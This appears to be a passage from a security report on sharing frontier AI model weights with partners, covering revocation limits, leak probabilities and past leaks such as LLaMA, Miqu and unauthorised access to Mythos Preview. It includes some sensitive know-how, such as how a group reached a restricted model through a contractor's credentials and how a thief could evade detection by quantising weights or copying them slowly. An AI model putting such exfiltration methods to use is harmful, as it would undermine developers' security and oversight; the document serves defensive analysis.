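The developer could ask partner 8 to delete version 1, as a contract might require. Groove tried to automate this step by removing the workspace and its contents from the evicted person's devices when it sent the eviction notice. Microsoft acknowledged that this could not delete anything the person had saved outside the workspace. A laboratory that runs a model will normally have the weights on several servers and in backups, and a thief's copy will be somewhere else.

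An attempt to recall WASTE itself failed. Nullsoft's website offered the program on about 28 May 2003. By 30 May, a notice had replaced it, telling everyone who had downloaded WASTE to destroy all copies and declaring any licence "void, revoked and terminated". *Nullsoft's WASTE communication system* (Lange, 2003), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces the notice. Other programmers kept the code and developed it further. BBPTeam (2026) announced a new release of one of the resulting versions in *BlackBelt WASTE* on 1 March 2026, almost 23 years after the notice.

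Vetted partners are much easier to hold to an instruction than anonymous downloaders, because the developer knows who they are, can sue them and can refuse to work with them again. An honest partner would probably delete its copy when asked. But if a hacker has already stolen the model from that partner, the hacker still has a copy, and a partner that leaked the model on purpose has already shown that it will break its promises. Deletion requests therefore work best on the partners who pose the least danger, but they are still worth making because each deleted copy is one fewer to steal later.

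Revoking access stops someone from receiving or opening files in the future. Recalling a copy would make a file they already have disappear or stop working. No key exchange between members can do that to a usable copy, but a partner whose special hardware needs repeated authorization to run the model doesn't hold a usable copy.

### What happened with video discs

Film studios faced the same limit when they sold encrypted discs to millions of people. A licensed player must contain secret keys to show the film, so anyone who extracts those keys from one player can decrypt the discs it plays. In 1999 programmers exposed the key of one licensed DVD player, which broke the encryption on DVDs. The studios could not change the discs they had already sold.

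The next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), protected Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, and its designers planned for such failures. Under the specification, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), each player has a set of device keys, and each disc has a Media Key Block containing encrypted data from which an authorised player can work out the key to the film. AACS also uses a tree, though a different kind from the one Wallner and colleagues recommended, so that the studios can exclude some players without sending anything to the rest.

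The blog Freedom to Tinker explained that the studios could revoke a player's extracted keys by altering new discs so that those keys no longer opened them. The usefulness of revocation therefore depended on how quickly the studios reacted to each leaked key. A revoked player could still play older discs, as Freedom to Tinker noted in another post. In the example of the eight partners, version 1 is like an old disc and version 2 like a new one.

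CITP Blog's *AACS: Slow Start on Traitor Tracing* (2007) reported in February 2007 that someone known as Arnezami had published a key that could apparently decrypt every disc then on sale. AACS's managers deactivated the keys of InterVideo's player, a program for watching films on a computer. New discs would not play on the old version of the program until users installed a free update (Fox News, 2015). Honest customers therefore had to act because someone else had extracted the keys, although owners of stand-alone players were unaffected. By 18 May 2007, attackers had broken the updated system too, as the title of CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) indicates.

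Even before these attacks, some people thought revocation alone was not enough. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) favoured a design called SPDC, which also let studios change the protective code that came with each new film, so they could fix flawed players as well as exclude them. The report still described this protection as time-limited. Its main advantage was that security could recover with new releases, but it could not secure a film again once someone had copied it.

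A simple model helps estimate how much value revocation can save. CITP Blog's *AACS: Modeling the Battle* (2007) assumed that the value of protecting a disc falls exponentially from the day of its release, in proportion to e^(−t/L) after t days. The constant L, measured in days, sets the speed of the decline, and about 63% of the total value arises in the first L days. The model also assumed that an attacker breaks into a new player every C days on average, at random times, and can then decrypt all the discs released so far.

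Suppose the attacker uses each player as soon as it is broken, and the studios immediately revoke it. A new disc is then safe until the next break-in. If that comes after t days, the studio has received a share 1 − e^(−t/L) of the value of protecting the disc. Averaged over possible break-in times, this share is C/(C + L), where C is the average number of days the attacker needs to break a player. If L is 100 days, the studio keeps half the value when C is 100 days and a fifth when C is 25 days.

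The same calculation works for a group of partners, with model versions in place of discs and partners in place of players. With L at 12 months and one partner compromised every 24 months on average, the group would keep 24/36, or two thirds, of the value of secrecy. If the group couldn't evict anyone and the first intruder stayed inside, that intruder would receive every later version, and secrecy would have no value for any of those versions. Eviction is well worth having on these assumptions, but they are generous, because the group would have to notice each break-in immediately.

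An old model may still be dangerous after its commercial value has faded. A studio loses little when an old film leaks, and a developer's commercial lead similarly fades as rivals catch up. But if version 1 can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, it still can after version 2 is released. The danger falls only as defences improve or equally capable models become available elsewhere, and both may happen more slowly than the developer releases new versions.

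## How the chance of a leak grows with the group

Every member that holds a full copy of the weights is another place they can leak from. Nobody can say precisely how likely a particular laboratory's copy is to leak, but simple probability shows how these risks combine across a group.

### From one member to many

Let p be the chance that a member becomes compromised within a year. The member then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If a second member faces the same risk, and nothing that happens to one affects the other, both get through with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n members the product is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

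1 − (1 − p)^n.

The values of p in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured p for organisations that hold frontier weights.

| Members | p = 0.1% a year | p = 1% a year | p = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

When the total risk is small, it is close to n times p, so doubling the membership nearly doubles it. The risk grows more slowly in large groups because some years would bring several leaks, and each of those years counts only once.

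Extra years have the same effect as extra members. Ten members over three years make 30 member-years, and if each member has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. A network that starts with two partners and adds two more each year reaches the same total, and the same 26% chance, by the end of its fifth year. A laboratory that is evicted still adds to the count each year, because it keeps its copy of the weights.

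The formula can also show how low each partner's p must be to meet a given limit on the group's risk. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 5% chance that at least one of ten partners leaks the weights within five years. Each partner's p must then be no more than about 0.1% a year, which means losing its copy about once in a thousand years.

The developer's own copy can leak too, so some risk exists even without sharing. If the developer and each of ten partners have a p of 1%, sharing raises the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 10.5%.

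### The weakest member and the people inside it

Real partners differ in how well they protect their files, so the group's chance of a leak is 1 minus the product of each member's chance of staying safe. Suppose nine laboratories each have a 0.5% chance of leaking, and the tenth member, perhaps a small evaluator with no security team, has a 10% chance. The group's chance of a leak is then 14%, compared with 4.4% without the tenth member.

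Halving the risk at all nine strong laboratories would reduce the total only to 12%, while halving it at the weak one would reduce it to 9.2%. The developer should therefore focus on the weakest partner. In a trust-only network, however, no central authority can make that partner improve, and in a friend-to-friend network most members may not know this partner exists.

The same arithmetic applies to the people inside each member. Suppose ten partners each give 20 staff access to the weights, and each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them, on purpose or by mistake. With 200 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18%. If each partner cut its list to ten people, the chance would fall to 9.5%, about the same reduction as dropping half the partners. Outside hackers add to this risk.

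Small individual risks are easy to dismiss because nothing happens on most days. Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar who studies security at nuclear sites, warns that insider threats may be improbable on any given day but become highly probable over time (Stanford News, *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, 2017).

### Chains of vouching

In a friend-to-friend network, the developer may know only the first partners. Suppose the developer vouches for laboratory A, A vouches for B, and B vouches for C. If each judgement is right 95% of the time, all three are right 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). In a chain of five judgements, all five are right 77% of the time.

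This product only approximates the chance that C is trustworthy. A careless B may still recommend an honest C, which raises C's chance above 86%. But if A is a front company, it may recommend B because B is another front, and the 95% no longer applies to that link.

Partners may also make the same mistake when judging whom to trust. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which draws on nuclear security, warns managers about the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that well-liked employees are trustworthy. Every partner linked to a friendly and admired research group could make the same error about it.

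For shared weights, the number of admissions matters more than the length of any one chain. A network that grows from one developer to 20 laboratories requires 19 judgements about whom to admit. If each judgement has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 19 are right is only 38%. That chance is the same whether the developer chooses every partner or each newcomer chooses the next. A wrong judgement doesn't always cause a leak, but it gives a full copy of the weights to someone who should not have one.

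### When members fail together

These products are correct only if members fail independently, and real laboratories often won't. If ten laboratories keep the weights with the same cloud provider, one break-in at the provider could expose all ten copies. A flaw in a program they all use to run the model could do the same.

Suppliers play a part in many break-ins. Third parties had a role in 48% of the data breaches in the latest yearly analysis by the telecoms company Verizon, according to its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reported that the share had doubled from 15% to 30% a year earlier. These figures don't measure how often one supplier's failure hits several customers at once, which would make members' failures depend on each other.

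If each member's p stays the same, shared causes of failure lower the chance of at least one leak, because more of the failures happen in the same years. Suppose ten members share a provider that has a 0.5% chance per year of a break-in that exposes them all, and each member's other risks bring that member's total to 1%. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 5.4%, compared with 9.6% if the members fail independently. If all the risk came from the provider, the chance would be 1%.

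In practice, though, a shared supplier often adds to p. If each laboratory has a 1% risk of its own and the supplier adds another 0.5% for the whole group, the chance of a leak rises from 9.6% to 10.0%. Sharing a supplier therefore makes a leak less likely only if the supplier replaces something riskier. This may well be the case for a small laboratory, since a large cloud company may run its servers more securely than the laboratory could.

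Members' risks also depend on one another because attackers choose their targets. If nine laboratories improve their security, a thief who still wants the weights can turn to the tenth, which raises its p even though its own security has not changed. Bunn (2004) made a related point in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan in a debate about guards at nuclear plants. Security systems have to withstand intelligent people, who may think of an attack that the designers did not, whereas safety systems guard against accidents and human error.

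The size of the group may change p. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards to nuclear facilities could backfire. In one of his models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because guards leave more of the work to one another. Six guards therefore provide no protection. Bunn showed that this result depends heavily on the assumed form of the effect. When he let each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness to 85% of its previous value, instead of subtracting a fixed amount, total protection rose far above Sagan's peak and never collapsed. Bunn noted that no public data existed on how strong such effects are.

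Laboratories could become less careful in the same way if each assumed that the others were watching for thieves. An extra guard can still make a nuclear plant safer, even on fairly pessimistic assumptions, because that guard may catch a thief the others miss. But an extra laboratory with a full copy gives the thief another place to try, so it makes a leak less likely only if its arrival makes the existing members more careful.

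### Requiring two members to fail

Bunn did see one clear advantage in a larger guard force. It can follow a two-man rule, under which nobody is ever alone with something that a single insider could use to cause a catastrophe. This rule is routine in handling nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule.

A network could apply the same idea if the developer split the weights so that no single member had a usable copy. A thief would then need to compromise two members. With ten members at 1%, the chance that at least two become compromised in the same year is

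1 − 0.99^10 − (10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9) = 0.43%.

The first term subtracted is the chance that no member fails, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. Requiring two failures cuts the yearly risk from 9.6% to 0.43%, a reduction by a factor of more than 20. Requiring three would cut it to about 0.01%.

The 0.43% holds only if the two failures are independent. Shared suppliers lowered the chance of a single leak, but they raise the chance of a double one:

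| Source of each member's 1% risk | At least one of ten compromised | At least two of ten compromised |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 9.6% | 0.43% |
| Half from a shared supplier | 5.4% | 0.61% |
| All from a shared supplier | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the two-member rule gives no protection, because any break-in at the supplier exposes everyone. A developer that splits its weights among ten laboratories should therefore check where those laboratories store their parts.

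The protection also weakens as the group grows, because a thief has more pairs of members to choose from. If each of 50 members independently has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least two fail is 8.9%, nearly as high as the chance of any leak among ten members. With 100 members, the chance that at least two fail rises to 26%.

This protection also weakens over time, because a thief can steal one part this year and another the next. Over three years, the chance that at least two of ten members fail at some point is 3.4%, compared with 1.3% if the thief had to get both parts within the same calendar year. The developer could prevent this build-up if it had a way to replace the parts regularly so that old and new ones could not be combined.

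### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate such probabilities from history. It calculates how long large groups could hide a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing. In the model, each of N people has a chance p per year of exposing the secret, deliberately or by accident. The model excludes discovery by outsiders.

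Grimes calculates φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the leak formula with people in place of laboratories. He then treats φ as the expected number of leaks per year, so the chance of exposure after t years is 1 − e^(−φt). The two methods nearly agree for small groups. If each of ten members has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of exposure over three years is 24.9% by Grimes's method and 26% by the leak formula. His method understates the risk for huge groups because φ can never exceed 1. Even if millions of people knew the secret, his formula would put the chance of exposure at 95% only after about three years.

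Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. One was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated the smallest p consistent with that assumption.

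| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Using the lowest of these values, Grimes calculated that a secret needing constant upkeep could involve about 2,500 people for five years, or 1,257 people for ten, before the chance of exposure passed 5%.

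*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes's curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time for groups whose members die off. This is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the faulty equations and noted that the main conclusions stood because they assumed a group of constant size. The corrected version adds up the risk year by year, as the member-year count does for a growing network.

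The criticism of the data is harder to answer. Robbins (2017) objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that Grimes had only three examples, all large American cases, and had guessed how many people were involved. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them had known about the programme, the estimated p would be a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledged this and said he had chosen large numbers on purpose, to be generous to the conspirators. Robbins also complained that the sample contains no secrets that people kept. Including them would lower the estimate of p. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied in the comments that three estimates were an improvement on none.

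For the 200 staff in the earlier example, Grimes's lowest value of p gives a 0.08% chance of a leak per year and his highest gives 4.8%, a range too wide to guide a decision about whether to share a model. The people who exposed these scandals could do so by telling reporters or officials about wrongdoing, and some acted out of conscience, whereas an employee who leaks weights has to copy a very large file and will often have a different motive, such as money. Grimes's estimates also leave out hackers, who may be the greater danger to a laboratory with honest staff. His work supports the general warning about large groups, but it can't be used to set p for partners who hold weights.

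### What is known about p

Figures on cyberattacks cover outside intruders, but they count many kinds of incident. The *2025 Information Risk Insights Study*, by the research company Cyentia, estimated that a typical organisation's yearly chance of a significant security incident rose from about 2.5% in 2008 to over 9%. Most such incidents would not give anyone a copy of a particular file. If one in nine did, p would be about 1%, but nobody has measured that fraction for model weights.

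The members of a weights network are also not typical organisations. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025) reports 620 times as many incidents per company among the largest corporations as among smaller businesses. A giant cloud company has far more systems to attack than a small evaluator, so many of its incidents may have nothing to do with the weights. A small evaluator that held frontier weights would attract attackers who would otherwise ignore it. A sector-wide average could therefore be badly wrong for either partner.

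Verizon's data can't show what share of all organisations suffered a breach, because it doesn't include the ones that had none. The latest edition pools breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 that police forces, security firms and other contributors reported, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The data can show how intruders got in. They used software flaws in 31% of these breaches, overtaking the use of stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time.

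Evidence on insiders has the same weakness. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This is a good reason to count security staff among the people who could leak the weights, but the figure doesn't show how many guards never stole anything.

The probability p may now be rising. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no people or AI systems were responding to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

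A developer would have to wait a long time to learn p from its own partners' record. Suppose ten partners hold the weights for three years without a leak. If p were 9.5%, this would still happen 5% of the time, so 30 member-years without a leak can't rule out any value below that with 95% confidence. Ruling out a p above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 member-years without a leak, or 30 years with ten partners. The partners' security and their attackers' skill would change long before then, and the record would include only the leaks that somebody had noticed.

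## What happened when developers gave weights to approved recipients

Developers have given unreleased models' weights to approved recipients on several occasions. These cases show how copies leaked and what the developers could do afterwards, but they are too few and too poorly documented to estimate p. The best-known case began on 24 February 2023, when Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA.

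### LLaMA

Meta invited researchers to apply for the weights of its LLaMA language models and decided each application separately, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The models came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

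The link led to a torrent, a download in which people fetching a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so deleting the post would not have removed the file. Someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that an AI researcher, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked files with those Meta had distributed and found them identical, so anyone with the torrent had the same usable copy as an approved researcher.

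Meta kept sharing LLaMA with approved researchers after the leak. Stopping would not have recovered the leaked copies. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the policy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model that was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

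Others welcomed the leak. Shawn Presser, an engineer who wrote instructions for downloading the files, thought unrestricted release would do at least ten times as much good as harm. An approved researcher who agreed with him could have seen leaking the weights as a public service. Checking that applicants are real researchers does not reveal which of them hold this view.

US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, given the "seemingly minimal protections". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had sent takedown notices or tracked the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in Meta's own restricted environment.

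How we judge the leak depends heavily on how many researchers Meta had approved. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time each of the scandals he studied came out. Under the same assumption, if N people had the weights for one week, each person's implied chance of leaking them over a full year is 1 − 0.5^(52/N). That is 30% if 100 people had them, but only 3.5% if 1,000 did. Meta would seem to have chosen its recipients badly in the first case, and to have chosen fairly reliable people but far too many of them in the second.

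Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Al-Sibai, a reporter at Futurism, reasoned that it was most likely someone Meta had given early access, since the model was meant only for researchers and governments. That is plausible, but a hacker who broke into an approved researcher's computer could have posted the same files. If Di Ferrante's comparison used another recipient's copy, the exact match means that Meta had not marked the two copies differently, so nobody could tell from the file whose copy was leaked.

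### A customer's employee posts Mistral's model

The next well-documented leak came from a much smaller group. On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that the model's scores on one test approached those of GPT-4, then the leading model. Some users guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised", after the French AI company Mistral.

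Quantising a model means storing each of its numbers less precisely to make its file smaller. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 35 at 4 bits. The model usually loses some quality, but it runs on cheaper hardware and its file is easier to carry out of a building.

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the guess. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Mistral finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B in late September 2023, so the customer had the weights for at most about four months before the leak.

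Mensch left a comment under the upload suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company did not seem to plan to have the model taken down. In his statement, Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, or say whether the watermark, a hidden mark that can show whose copy leaked, had helped Mistral find them.

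Mistral had little reason to worry because the model was old and the company was already working on better ones. A takedown would not have achieved much either. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked the site to remove the model out of respect for Mistral, and others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Someone had also converted the files to an unquantised format, although this cannot restore the precision lost in quantisation.

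The Miqu leak is stronger evidence about trusted partners than the LLaMA leak, because Mistral dealt with a few customers it had selected itself. By Mensch's account, the leaker was one employee of a customer, not the customer's management. The customer may have been a reasonable choice of partner, but trusting it also meant trusting every employee who could reach the file, most of whom Mistral had probably never met.

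### Stable Diffusion and GPT-2

An earlier leak involved Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. In August 2022, Stability AI offered the model to researchers first. The company said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that Hugging Face would host the weights for those granted access and that a public release would follow soon. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, the model reportedly appeared on 4chan before its release date, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The official release followed on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

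This case is weak evidence about how well partners keep a lasting secret, because the recipients knew that everyone would soon have the weights and may have thought a leak was harmless. But it does show that a developer that needs time to prepare safeguards can't count on even a short period of restricted access.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the main example of weights that stayed private until the developer chose to publish them. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. Before releasing the largest version, OpenAI worked with four research partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

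Some of these partners may never have received the larger models' weights. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI signed a legal agreement to provide its model "and/or" gave partners a secure sampling interface, which let them generate text from the larger models without holding the weights. The paper doesn't specify which partners received which form of access. The Texas researchers were studying how easy GPT-2's text was to detect after fine-tuning. They couldn't have fine-tuned a model through a simple sampling interface, but they could have fine-tuned the smaller versions that were already public.

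The agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, was much stricter than sharing based on trust alone. Partners could use the model only for purposes named in their own contract and could not give it to anyone else. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. Their liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. In their summary, Solaiman and colleagues do not mention any security standard for storing the file or any duty to delete it when the agreement ended.

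No leak of the largest version became known before OpenAI published it in November 2019, nine months after the announcement. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if all four partners held the full weights for the whole nine months, that is only three member-years. If each partner had a 63% chance of leaking the weights in a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no leak over that period.

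People also had less reason to steal GPT-2 than they would a frontier model today, because they could build something similar. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and at least one group of students published a comparable model. A partner who wanted the public to have such a model could wait for someone else to release one.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited number of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview through a partner scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely because of its hacking ability. On the day it announced the scheme, a handful of people in a private online forum also gained access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

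One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with this person's credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. Weaknesses at two outside companies therefore contributed to the incident, and neither company was one of the partners Anthropic had announced.

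The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, about two weeks after the group first gained access. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of effects on its core systems. In late April the technology site VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the group's access.

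None of these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights. The group sent requests to a model running on machines that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so Anthropic could end the access by cancelling credentials or closing the connection. The reports do not establish when Anthropic did so, but another event that year shows that developers can withdraw such access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access after a US export order in June shut down other versions of Mythos, while early testers such as Cisco kept theirs.

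Withdrawing access does not undo what people did while they had it. An attacker with two weeks' access to a model that is good at finding software flaws could collect flaws to exploit later. Users can also train another model on the answers they receive, so that it picks up some of the original's abilities. *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale. A model trained this way may be less capable than the original, and its makers do not obtain the original's weights, but the original's developer cannot recall it.

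David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, was not surprised by the Mythos incident. Anthropic had given about 40 companies access, but he thought thousands of people across them probably had it, which made unauthorised use nearly inevitable. The group got in through a contractor, so even a complete list of staff with access at the 40 companies would have missed the person whose credentials it used.

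### The cases side by side

| Case | Recipients | Vetting | Time to leak | What got out | Can the developer recall it? | Source publicly identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Four research groups | Negotiated agreements | No known leak in nine months | Nothing known | Not by technical means, if a partner held weights | No leak to trace |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Researchers | Access on request | Apparently days before public release | Weights | No | No |
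| LLaMA, 2023 | Researchers | Case by case | One week | Weights | No | No |
| Miqu, 2024 | A few customers | Selected by Mistral | At most about four months | Quantised weights | No | Only as a customer's employee |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 40 companies, plus contractors | Selected by Anthropic | Same day | Use of the model | Yes, by ending access | Only as a contractor's worker |

The table can't show how often sharing fails, because leaks make news and many partners may have kept weights safe for years without anyone writing about it.

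Mythos Preview was the most restricted model and had the fastest breach, but this doesn't show that careful selection is useless. It attracted far more attention than a research model would have, and the group got in through a supplier. Whether developers shared weights or only access made a clearer difference. Anthropic could still stop the unauthorised use, while Meta and Mistral could only ask people to delete their copies.

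### Why one copy is enough

The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu closely follow the pattern that Biddle and colleagues described in 2002, in which only a few people need to start with a copyable version. For a film, those people could be experts who break the copy protection, after which everyone else can copy the unprotected file without any skill. An approved recipient of weights doesn't need that expertise, because the files they receive can already be copied.

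The number of copies can then grow quickly. If everyone who has the file passes it to one new person each day, one copy becomes two after a day, four after two days and 1,024 after ten. If the developer then found and shut down the original source, 1,023 other copies would remain.

Biddle and colleagues list five things a darknet needs: a way to add files, a way to distribute them, devices to use them on, a way to search for them and somewhere to store them. LLaMA's leaker needed to supply only the file. People found it through message boards and GitHub, downloaded it by torrent and stored it on their own machines. Many already had computers that could run at least the smaller versions.

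The 2002 paper found that legal action worked best against central points. Courts made the music-sharing service Napster police its central index, and the number of users fell along with the number of songs listed. Hugging Face is a similar central point, so a complaint from Mistral could have made Miqu harder to find. No single operator can remove a torrented file from everyone's computer.

A file's spread also depends on how well groups are connected. Biddle and colleagues point out that if people share only within isolated groups, even weak copy protection works very well, because someone in each group would have to break it again. A leaked model could also stay within one group if its members had reasons not to share it further. Whoever posted LLaMA on 4chan made it available to anyone, so its spread no longer depended on connections between groups.

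### Models that need expensive hardware

The argument is less convincing for models that few people can run. When friends swapped cassettes, almost everyone had a tape player. *Computing* quotes Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, who expected hardware needs to limit LLaMA's use more than anything else, because most people didn't own machines that could run the largest version.

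Memory is the first obstacle. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes, which a good home graphics card could provide. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA could run on a single A100, a data-centre chip that people could rent for a few dollars an hour. At 16 bits per parameter, the 65-billion-parameter version takes up about 130 gigabytes, more than the larger type of A100 can hold, so running it uncompressed takes at least two of them.

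A frontier model may be much larger, but renting hardware for it can still be affordable. The weights of a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. They would fit on thirteen 80-gigabyte chips, and 16 would leave some working space. At $3 per chip per hour, the 16 chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. That would deter most hobbyists, but not a company, a government or a well-funded criminal gang.

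File size is an even weaker barrier. In 2002 Biddle and colleagues thought only very determined people would download films, because renting one legally was so much easier. At 100 megabits per second, the 130-gigabyte LLaMA file takes about three hours to download, and the hypothetical frontier model takes about 22.

Costly hardware reduces the number of people who can use a leaked model, but it mainly excludes those who would have done the least damage. The cost of hardware also matters less over time. Other people can quantise the model so that it needs less memory, as someone did before posting Miqu. A person who cannot run the file today can store it until hardware becomes cheaper, or pass it to someone who can run it.

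Authorities might be able to intervene through the hardware, because anyone who rents 16 data-centre chips has to go through a cloud company. The company could refuse a suspicious customer if it knew what the customer planned to run. This would not stop a government or large company that has its own machines.

### Thefts that nobody announces

LLaMA and Miqu became public because somebody posted them. A spy agency or rival company that stole weights would have strong reasons to keep them secret, since posting them would start an investigation and make them less valuable by giving competitors the same model. It could run the model on its own machines without sending the developer any requests.

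This context matters when reading Bengio and colleagues' statement that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. The statement also evidently leaves out cases such as LLaMA and Miqu, in which approved recipients were the likely or confirmed source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some developers had promised to protect their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. It cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

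Incidents since then have not clearly changed the record for frontier models. The intruders at Fireworks AI reached customers' incomplete models in October 2026. That same month, AiSeek's news digest *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reported that researchers at Cathedral had used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems. The researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data and, unlike a thief, reported the access. Anthropic said that they had not accessed any model weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it closed the access the same day.

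The public record is also quite likely to show no thefts even if several have happened. Suppose each theft has a one in five chance of becoming public within a few years, independently of the others. If there had been five thefts, the chance that none had become public would be 0.8^5, or 33%. With ten thefts, it would be 11%. The one in five figure is only an illustration, and the true chance may well be lower for thefts by skilled government hackers.

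A partner may not notice the theft of its own copy either. Its best chance of noticing is often during the transfer, because a sudden transfer of 1,000 gigabytes stands out on a network that normally sends much less. A thief who shrinks the model by quantising it before copying it out, or sends it in small pieces over several months, is much harder to notice.

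## Tracing a leaked copy to its source

Meta apparently gave its approved researchers identical LLaMA files, so the leaked copy did not show who had posted it. A developer can avoid this by giving each partner slightly different weights. The differences form a hidden fingerprint that shows whose copy leaked. Film studios were using the same idea two decades ago.

### The film previews of 2004

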